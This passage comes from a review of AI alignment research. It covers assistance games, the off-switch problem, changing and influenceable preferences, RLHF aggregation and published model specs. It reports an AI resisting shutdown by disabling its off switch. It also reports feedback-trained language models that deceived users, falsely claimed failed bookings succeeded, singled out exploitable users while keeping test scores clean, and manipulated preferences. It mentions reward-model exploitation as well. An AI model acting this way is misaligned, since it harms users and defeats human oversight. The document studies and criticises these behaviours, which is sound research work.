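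*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch if the person is fallible, so designers shouldn't use learning methods that produce a single best estimate. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient. *Human Control* (2023) gives demanding conditions under which an assistance-game robot shuts down when it should. Among other things, the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the robot must know everything the person has observed. The second condition fails when the passenger sees a cyclist in the car's blind spot.

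### Can anyone solve these games?

Assistance games are also hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to keep track of only the current state and its beliefs about θ, which reduces the problem to planning by a single agent that can't see part of the state, but such planning is still very slow in general. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient algorithms for a version in which the two players meet repeatedly. In the long run, the algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent of what the best joint strategy would have earned, and the researchers prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Special cases can be easier, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can settle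 the robot's uncertainty.

A worst-case limit may not matter much in games with some structure. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had an assistant help a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without showing the assistant the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. The player and the assistant each gain 1 point for every correct block and lose 1 for every wrong one.

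A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess:

1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
2. A search program uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and chooses the assistant's action.
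3. After each batch of games, the network trains on the real plans, the person's real moves and the choices the search made.

With a simulated player, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The player's own actions fell from 200 to 158, and more of the house got finished.

The simulated player had to be a good model of a person, which took more than predictive accuracy. A network that imitated recorded players predicted each next action best, but its small errors added up, and it finished only 71 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for real people. Adding some planning made its predictions slightly worse but raised the figure to 91 per cent. Simulated players that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants. Models based on near-optimal play predicted people badly and produced the worst assistants.

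Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, which they rated from 1 to 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper scored 1.7, AssistanceZero scored 3.1, and an expert human scored 4.0. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

The experiment shows that computation is less of an obstacle than it seemed, but it doesn't address the problem of missing hypotheses. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's expectations were about right, and every move during training could be scored against the true plan. The experiment also didn't include an off switch.

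Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the user's hidden task was done. They argue that an assistant would then gain less by deceiving the user, because the judge knows the task. This should help against tricks like the robot hand's, which worked because the person saw only one view. But the judge would again be a learned reward, and an assistant trained hard enough against it could find its mistakes too. Tasks with hidden tests, such as programming, seem like the best place to start, because the tests can catch errors that neither the user nor a judge would notice.

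## What if preferences change, or the machine changes them?

Assistance games, like nearly all the other methods described so far, assume that a person has one fixed reward function. But people's preferences change in ordinary ways. Exoskeleton wearers adapt to their device, and someone who rides for a month in a car that follows other cars closely may stop minding the short gap.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large body of research on how preferences change. Hunger alters how impatient people are and which risks they accept. Adolescents are especially sensitive to their peers' approval, while older people give more weight to close relationships. Choosing between options often makes people like the one they picked more and the one they rejected less, mostly when they had no strong preference to begin with. Even asking about a preference can help to form it. This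 is a problem for active queries, because a robot that asks someone 30 questions about lane changes may create some of the preferences it then learns.

Sometimes a stable preference underlies a changing one. A person who stops ordering a dish after learning what is in it may have wanted healthy food all along, so a robot could aim for what they would prefer if they were well informed. Tan and colleagues call this a partial solution, because informed preferences can change too.

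### A model in which the reward can change

A car that nudges into a lane changes what another driver does for a few seconds, but a program that someone uses every day could change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It consists of:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A for the machine
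- a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states, which cover anything that affects how they judge events, including moods and beliefs
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) of each next state of the world and of the person, given the machine's action.

The machine's action a can change the person's preferences θ. Each event has a score for each θ, and the model does not specify which score counts. This is harmless if one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, but otherwise the designer has to choose which score to use.

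In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He is a conspiracy theorist at the next step if it shows them, and goes back to normal if it doesn't.

| | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's reward | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob's reward | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and the system runs for five days. The next table gives the total reward for two policies under several objectives.

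| Whose preferences count | Leave him alone | Show them every day | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | 50 | 300 | Show |
| Bob's at the end | 50 | 500 | Show |
| Bob's at the start | 50 | −500 | Leave alone |
| Those Bob would have had without the system | 50 | −500 | Leave alone |
| Bob's today, ignoring all later days | 10 | −100 | Leave alone |
| Both Bobs', acting only if neither loses by it | 50 and −500 | −500 and 500 | Leave alone |

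In the first row, the system could earn 50 by serving ordinary Bob. It earns more if it upsets him once, losing 100, and then collects 100 a day from the changed Bob.

Carroll and colleagues loosely match these objectives to existing methods. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks resemble the first row, since people click on what they want at that moment. RLHF resembles the second, because a rater judges a reply after reading it, by which time it may have influenced them. IRL resembles the third if the demonstrations come before the robot acts.

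Judging by Bob's initial preferences seems safe here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, this standard would keep him one. It can also push people into lives they dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward urges him to become a poet and keeps him one.

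Shortening the system's horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks only one day ahead leaves Bob alone, because converting him yields a benefit only from the third day. But it would serve clickbait to a reader who enjoys it today and trusts the site less tomorrow, because it doesn't look far enough ahead to count the lost trust. A longer horizon, however, can lead the system to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the average reward after the change beats the best average without it, a system that maximises the person's reward at each moment will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

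The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π qualifies only if, for every θ the person could reach:

expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ if the system does nothing

The system picks a Pareto-optimal policy from those that qualify, treating each θ as a separate party. This protects every version of the person, but often the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

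### Sour grapes and future selves

Philosophers and economists were debating changing preferences long before recommender systems existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which unintentionally shift to fit what a person can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox is no longer frustrated, but it would be odd to count that as a success for whoever put the grapes out of reach.

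A machine trained to satisfy people could learn to change their preferences so that they are content with less. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her does. Alice ends up content with her unhealthy diet, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start. Adapting one's preferences isn't always bad. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming is better off than one who keeps longing to run marathons.

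L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty for judging by initial preferences. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't consult the preferences they will have as a parent, and Paul argues that their present preferences give them no rational basis for the decision. An assistant that knew their present preferences perfectly would face the same problem.

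L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew pointed out that a manipulative nudge could make people approve of it, and suggested that they should approve both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues' rule extends this test from a single nudge to a whole policy.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew gives a less cautious answer: choose by a weighted average of what one's past, present and future selves value. If ordinary Bob gets weight w and conspiracy theorist Bob gets 1 − w, the daily values are:

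leave alone: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

show: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

The system should leave Bob alone if w is above about 0.65. This allows trade-offs that requiring agreement would rule out, but somebody has to set w and put both Bobs' rewards on one scale. If the weights depended on how long Bob held each view, the system could increase the new view's weight by converting him early. Carroll and colleagues add that reassessing the weights at each decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

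### Do trained systems learn to influence people?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling users that a failed booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.

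In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with the rest, so its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. Even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to stop the harm in these conversations. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the trained model then tried to talk people out of booking at all instead of lying to them.

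Most of this is flattery and deception, which can win approval without changing what anyone wants. The advice about smoking comes closest to Bob's case, but the researchers call that set-up unrealistic because the simulated users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Real people may also be harder to fool. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies models optimised for simulated audiences, notes that real users can use outside knowledge and penalise invented information.

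*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions of the chatbot, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that behaved like a close friend.

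| Friendly versions compared with cold ones | Difference on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful, whole month | no significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 |

Over time, people enjoyed the friendly versions less but grew sadder at parting from them. A single conversation had no significant effect on people's intentions a month later, so the change seems to need repeated use. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate one extra such case for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one. The month of friendly chat had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

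A company that trained on ratings from first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later. It would still be right to expect people to find the chatbot more engaging, since the friendly versions stayed slightly more engaging to the end. The larger worry is that using the chatbot increased the demand for similar ones, so later feedback would seem to justify building more of them.

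Kirk and colleagues set the friendliness by hand, so their trial doesn't show that training on feedback produces it. Williams and colleagues show that such training can produce harmful influence, but they tested it only on simulated users. A stronger test would repeatedly retrain a chatbot on real users' ratings, within safe limits, and compare what those users want with what a control group wants.

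### When a faithful assistant holds people back

An assistant could also influence people by remembering their past preferences too well. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn from people's preferences while the models' output shapes those preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models such a loop mathematically. At each step, an assistant moves its estimate of the user's values a fraction r of the way towards their current values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate and a fraction w of the way towards whatever suits the user's circumstances.

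Suppose those circumstances drift by v per step. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the user eventually trails behind them by:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / r)

When w and r are both 0.1, an assistant with α = 0.2 triples the lag, from 10v to 30v. This happens without any attempt to persuade, because the assistant keeps acting on a slightly outdated picture of the user and the user drifts back towards it. Faster learning (a larger r) shortens the lag. But nobody has measured α for real assistants, and the model assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, which people often dispute.

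### Judging a system by how it changes people

Kanwal and Tran argue that machines will inevitably shape preferences, so designers should govern how they do it. In Constructive Alignment, the system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over time, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
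- Reflective endorsement: the person should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: it may shift preferences only so far, and only so fast, compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

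Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because as a conspiracy theorist he is glad of what happened. Epistemic integrity would protect him, provided the theories are false. Kanwal and Tran can apply this constraint because they model beliefs separately from preferences, whereas a DR-MDP can combine both in θ.

This is still a sketch, because Kanwal and Tran don't say how to measure the conflict between someone's wants and values, how much influence is too much, or which baseline to use. They suggest that a teaching program might be compared with a human tutor, and concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

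### Is any standard neutral?

These choices are open to the objection that "legitimate influence" just means influence the designer approves of. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100.

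These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can distinguish the two cases. Requiring agreement leaves Diana on the sofa. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, and it's unclear what it would mean for a news feed, which has to show something.

One reply is to use more information than the rewards contain. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that a designer needs to know what caused a change. If someone's answers changed because they thought the question through, the machine should follow the new ones. If the answers changed because the person stopped considering some of the facts, it arguably should not. The trainer can also get Diana off the sofa without misleading her, while the conspiracy theories work by giving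 Bob false beliefs.

Another option is to ask people in advance how they are willing to be changed. Diana may have installed the trainer because she knows what she is like when she is tired, while Bob is unlikely to have agreed to his conversion. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly. Permission doesn't settle everything, though. Alice asked her assistant to refuse fast food, and it is hard to say how long it should keep refusing once she has calmly changed her mind.

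Both replies still rely on values, such as honesty and consent, and shared social norms would have to fill some of the gaps. But far more people accept those values than accept any particular way of weighing Bob's two selves. Carroll and colleagues observe that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and they hope that machines can too.

Developers could start with trials like Kirk and colleagues', asking participants beforehand which changes they would welcome, then comparing the participants with a control group several weeks later. Someone would still have to choose the questions, but even a simple set would show when people want a product more but enjoy it less.

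## Are preferences the right thing to align a machine with?

Even if a designer could measure exactly what people want and be sure that the machine hadn't changed their wants, someone would still have to decide whether the machine should aim to give people what they want. Preferentists think it should, because in their view preferences represent human values well enough that aligning a machine means satisfying people's preferences.

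### The case for preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on both IRL and assistance games, sets out three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

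Following the first principle means respecting people's own judgement. An exoskeleton wearer who likes unusually short steps gets them, even if an engineer can't see why. Designers can measure preferences, at least roughly, and they don't need a theory of the good life, which their users would never agree on.

Economists like preferences for similar reasons. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a tradition that treats the satisfaction of preferences as a proxy for welfare. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which he began to develop in 1938, made it unnecessary to ask what goes on in people's heads. Someone who buys tea when they could have bought coffee at the same price has revealed that they prefer tea.

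Amartya Sen criticised this approach in his essay "Rational Fools" (1977). People sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think is right although it leaves them worse off, so their choices don't always show what is good for them. In a later example of Sen's, a polite guest won't take the last apple from a bowl but will take one when there are two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. A learner could account for both choices only if its designer already knew the social norm and added a feature for it.

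Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a detour may show only that someone didn't know about a shorter route. Li also cites both critics' objections about welfare, which are that preferences can rest on false information and can adapt to bad circumstances.

These criticisms weaken Russell's third principle more than his first. A preferentist can treat behaviour as fallible evidence and aim for what people would want if they were well informed. The harder question is whether even accurate, informed preferences are the right target.

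### Four assumptions

Tan and colleagues break preferentism down into four theses:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
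- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Few people defend all four together, but most alignment methods rely on at least two of them. IRL, RLHF and DPO all assume that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well, and that optimising it leads to aligned behaviour.

### Values are richer than rankings

A preference is only an ordering of options. Suppose a passenger prefers a country road to the motorway. They may be afraid of lorries or like the view. If the motorway closes to lorries for a day, a passenger who fears lorries will want to use it, but one who likes the view won't. The car couldn't learn which passenger it has from a hundred more comparisons between the two roads on ordinary days.

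Tan and colleagues therefore want machines to learn the concepts behind people's choices, such as honesty, health or beauty. Philosophers call these concepts "thick" because people use them to describe something as well as to evaluate it, whereas calling something "better" only evaluates it. Treating each concept as another feature in a reward function is a start, but Tan and colleagues think it oversimplifies them. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, someone has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to doing it.

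Rewards that depend only on the current state and action also can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the state includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories can express it, but such functions are so flexible that one of them assigns a value of 1 only to what the person did, and that function explains nothing.

Most of these objections apply to simple reward functions rather than to preferences. A language model can already label negotiators as "versatile" or not fairly well from three examples, without a definition. The point about reasons is harder to answer, because two people who rank options identically today for different reasons may want different things tomorrow. Asking people why they chose something, as Basu did by asking which feature mattered most, is an easy partial remedy.

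### When neither option is better

Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable or incomparable.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this. Suppose the person would choose each country half the time, so the model assigns the two equal value. The second country then improves its offer slightly by adding a larger flat. The person would take the improved offer over the original one 95 per cent of the time, so the model values the flat at about 2.9 (with β = 1). It must then predict that the person would also choose the improved offer over staying at home 95 per cent of the time. But a larger flat rarely settles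 a choice between freedom and security, and many people would still be torn.

Li cites two experiments on decision-making in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. A preferentist could say that these people had a preference but hadn't worked it out yet. That is surely true of some hard choices, though it's hard to see what further fact someone could use to work out exactly how much floor space would make up for a given loss of political freedom.

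A machine that assigns the person a complete utility function anyway will score one country slightly higher and may steer them towards it. Tan and colleagues think a good assistant would explain the differences and leave the decision to the person.

### Does rationality require a utility function?

One reply is that gaps in people's preferences are a human weakness that an advanced machine wouldn't share. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires complete preferences, meaning the agent can rank any two options, and a well-known argument holds that an agent with gaps can be exploited.

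Suppose the emigrant holds the offer with the larger flat. They have no preference between that and staying at home, so they agree to give it up and stay. They also have no preference between staying and the original offer, so they agree to take that. They have now swapped the larger flat for the smaller one and gained nothing.

Tan and colleagues cite a solution from Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, in which the agent follows a rule never to accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the larger flat, the emigrant would refuse the smaller one. The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past, but this seems a minor drawback, and sensible people often do something similar.

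This matters for the design of general assistants. An assistant that gets a reward of 10 for writing a limerick and 2 for completing a tax return, and maximises its total reward across all its tasks, would have an incentive to talk its user into asking for limericks. Tan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant preferences only between ways of doing the same series of tasks, and none between one series and another. It would then try to do the tax return well but have no reason to influence which task the user chose.

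They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale, and that uncertainty about the user's goals, as in an assistance game, may also remove bad incentives. They show that designers don't have to build utility maximisers, but not that a carefully limited one would be unsafe.

### What are raters telling us?

In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, people helped train a simulated one-legged robot by picking the clip that looked more like a backflip, though they presumably had no personal wish for backflips. Likewise, the experts who scored trajectories for Waymo's dataset judged the driving of a car they were never going to ride in.

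Tan and colleagues argue that most comparisons used in RLHF are judgements against a standard, because developers ask raters which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless. In their view, the standard is the target of alignment, and the comparisons are data for learning it. This seems to be their most useful point for anyone who collects feedback, because it affects whom to ask and what to do when people disagree.

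The wearer is the authority on which gait feels best, so two wearers who disagree can both be right. But a rater can be wrong about whether a reply is harmful. When most raters fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, averaging their answers trains the model to make the same mistake.

The wording of the question matters too. In an example from Tan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. The same users might still think that nobody should release it, after considering the law and the stories' authors. In that case, a learner that infers the second answer from the first will be wrong, however many people respond.

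### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Tan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of human choice. The model applies, for example, to a driver stuck behind a cyclist, who can squeeze past at once, wait ten seconds and pass with plenty of room, or follow the cyclist to the next junction.

1. Evaluate. The driver assesses the options separately for each value at stake, such as delay, the cyclist's safety and courtesy.
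2. Commensurate. The driver combines these assessments into an overall ranking, as far as they can. On an ordinary day, safety might rule out squeezing past, and delay might then decide between the other two. With an injured child in the back, the same driver might weigh things differently. Some options may stay unranked.
3. Decide. The driver acts on the ranking, with the usual slips.

An ordinary reward function merges the first two stages into one set of weights. If the driver squeezes past on the way to the hospital, IRL may assign a low weight to cyclists' safety, as if the driver cared little about cyclists. In the three-stage model, the driver's view of the cyclist's safety can stay the same while the trade-off changes.

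Learning all this from behaviour alone would be even harder than learning a reward, because there is more to infer from the same actions. Tan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply the approximate meanings of the concepts. Their model is a research proposal, and it would be worth testing whether it predicts people better than a reward function with a few context features, because they report no experiment showing this.

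### Ten people and a cyclist

The fourth thesis has a theorem behind it. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered a group of people who all maximise expected utility, and a planner who does so too. If the planner prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should assign the same probability to being each one.

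RLHF pools many people's comparisons, but it doesn't compute this sum. Suppose ten people compare clips of a car overtaking a cyclist. Six are drivers, who value a close pass 1 point more than a wide one because it saves time. Four are cyclists, who value the wide pass 10 points more. If we can put everyone's preferences on one scale, the close pass benefits the drivers by 6 points in total and the wide pass benefits the cyclists by 40.

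| How people answer | Share who choose the close pass | Pass that the pooled reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 60% | Close |
| Boltzmann errors, β = 3 | 57% | Close |
| Boltzmann errors, β = 1 | 44% | Wide |

Careful answers lead to the worse result because each comparison counts as one vote, however much is at stake, so six mild preferences outweigh four strong ones. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call this kind of loss "distortion". Random errors happen to help here because the drivers, who care less, make more of them, but a developer can hardly rely on that.

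If we add clips in which the car follows the cyclist to the junction, the drivers like this option least, while the cyclists rank it between the wide pass and the close one. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling people's comparisons in RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point from each person for every option they rank below it.

| | Points from six drivers | Points from four cyclists | Total |
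|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Pass wide | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Follow | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If people answer without error, the wide pass now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two passes and following is nobody's favourite. The learned reward therefore depends on which clips the developer happened to include.

Changing the voting rule won't remove every such problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet three modest conditions for every possible set of rankings. The method must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not simply follow one person. Using the strength of people's preferences avoids the theorem, but requires justifying a common scale for comparing strength between people.

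### People who weren't asked, and wishes that shouldn't count

If the four cyclists hadn't been among the raters, every rater would have chosen the close pass, and no method of aggregation could have corrected the result. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing raters who would suffer most from a mistake, or even giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. Such people often also know more about the harm, whereas a driver may never have felt a lorry go by half a metre away.

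Some preferences arguably shouldn't count at all. Harsanyi himself left out those based on malice, envy or sadism. Most people would agree with him, but excluding preferences requires a standard for judging them, and the preferences themselves don't supply one.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem involves far more people than a few sadists. They cite UNICEF's estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. In some countries most people do. They also cite a European survey in which 68 per cent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

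The figure on corruption is weaker evidence than the figure on physical punishment, because someone can believe that bribery works and still wish it didn't. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that tolerance of corruption is often a rational response to bad institutions. The corruption figure is therefore mainly evidence against copying what people do, and a preferentist who wants to align machines with informed preferences could accept it.

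People also disagree about how AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how a language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant expert consensus, some meant hearing all sides, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Among the 15 per cent who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't.

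The answers averaged only 40 words, so a person who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Still, averaging preferences can't satisfy both groups on human-likeness. A setting that each user can change would do better, and many respondents asked for something like it, a model that behaves one way by default and another on request.

### Norms for a role

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several things a machine could align with. Suppose a passenger who is usually reckless when late tells their car to get to the airport as fast as possible, not knowing that their flight has been delayed.

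| Target | What the car would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Drive as fast as it physically can |
| Intentions | Take the quickest route and drive normally |
| Revealed preferences | Speed, as the passenger does when late |
| Informed preferences | Mention the delay and slow down |
| Interests | Avoid a stressful rush, even if the passenger wants one |
| Values | Get there in time without endangering anyone |

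Gabriel favours aligning machines with values because each of the other targets can lead a machine to harm the user or somebody else. People disagree about values too, so he thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

Tan and colleagues make this more specific by tying the standard to the machine's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant would. In Li's healthcare example, nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis. The two roles work well because they differ, and pooling nurses' and physicians' preferences would blur that difference.

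The people affected should negotiate these standards. Cyclists and drivers need to agree only on how much room a car must leave, not on how much a minute is worth. Negotiation also avoids the need for one powerful system that works out and optimises everybody's preferences. Tan and colleagues think that such a system would be computationally intractable and that no developer would have a realistic incentive to build it impartially.

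But people may never agree. Tan and colleagues reply that many uses of AI barely affect outsiders, so people who disagree can each use their own system. Where outsiders are affected, they say, a machine could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. They add that agreeing on a norm is easier than agreeing on a way to rank every outcome for everyone. This last point is convincing, but the appeal to negotiation is less so, because a machine that predicts the result of an imaginary negotiation needs a model of what each side wants, which brings back all the difficulties of preference learning.

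### A floor that preferences can't override

Kazeev and Phan have a different worry, that a fair negotiation may endorse something bad, such as nepotism, if most of the parties accept it. They propose fixed limits instead. The machine should solve the user's problem as competently as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. It could help write a persuasive sales pitch but couldn't invent a customer's testimonial.

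Preferences still matter above the floor. They can settle matters of form, such as language and formality, and trade-offs in which neither side is simply mistaken, such as how much weight career advice should give to family obligations.

Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit rather than as one goal among several because a machine that optimizes only for outcomes might learn to lie for people's own good. For example, exaggerating a medicine's benefits could make patients more likely to take it, but their proposal would still forbid the machine from exaggerating.

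One objection is that the floor of accuracy, competence and lawfulness reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part has an external test. Facts can refute a claim, and results can show that a plan was bad, whatever the majority thinks. This reply works well for accuracy and fairly well for competence. It works less well for lawfulness, because laws can be unjust. Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness as support for predictable, impartial rules rather than obedience to every statute.

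The floor also seems too low for Kazeev and Phan's own examples. They report that physical punishment in the home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could describe its harms accurately, then help a parent carry it out, without lying or breaking the law. They say that separate limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain, but their proposal then relies heavily on those limits, which need their own justification.

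### Do norms rest on preferences anyway?

A preferentist can reply that norms matter only because of what people want. Drivers should leave cyclists room because cyclists don't want to be hit or frightened. If a rule served no wish that anyone has or would have on reflection, it would be hard to say why a machine should follow it.

The critics concede some of this. Tan and colleagues say that everyone might, on reflection, prefer a policy that lets authors veto the copying of their work. Kazeev and Phan describe their floor as what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would want to encounter. Both positions come close to a form of preferentism based on ideal preferences.

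Norms still differ from summed preferences in two ways. First, a norm can protect the four cyclists even if there are six thousand drivers, whereas in a sum, enough small conveniences will outweigh any finite harm. Second, people can inspect a norm, argue about it and notice when a machine breaks it, which is much harder with a reward model trained on a million comparisons. The second difference matters to designers whichever philosophical theory is right. They can use preferences as evidence for which norms to adopt without having the machine maximise those preferences.

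### What developers do now

Researchers still mostly talk about preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they don't define. The leading developers now also publish written standards. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains what values and behaviour the company wants from its model and why, and calls the document a crucial part of training.

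OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both.

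Preferences matter a lot in this scheme, but within limits. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed rules on style, so style can follow what each person likes. The model should also use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. But it should take a side on a question only if the user asks it to, not merely because it thinks the user would like to hear that side.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against two opposite mistakes. One is to optimise for immediate approval, which fails people when they have overlooked something. The other is to have a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces their judgement with its own. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but its prediction of regret doesn't count as the user's decision. This rejects revealed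 preference as the target and limits what a machine may do with informed preferences, even when it predicts them correctly.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The five values often conflict, and a list of values, like a list of features without weights, doesn't show how to trade one off against another. He also regrets that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, though this may make little practical difference. Side effects often fall on people who aren't in the conversation.

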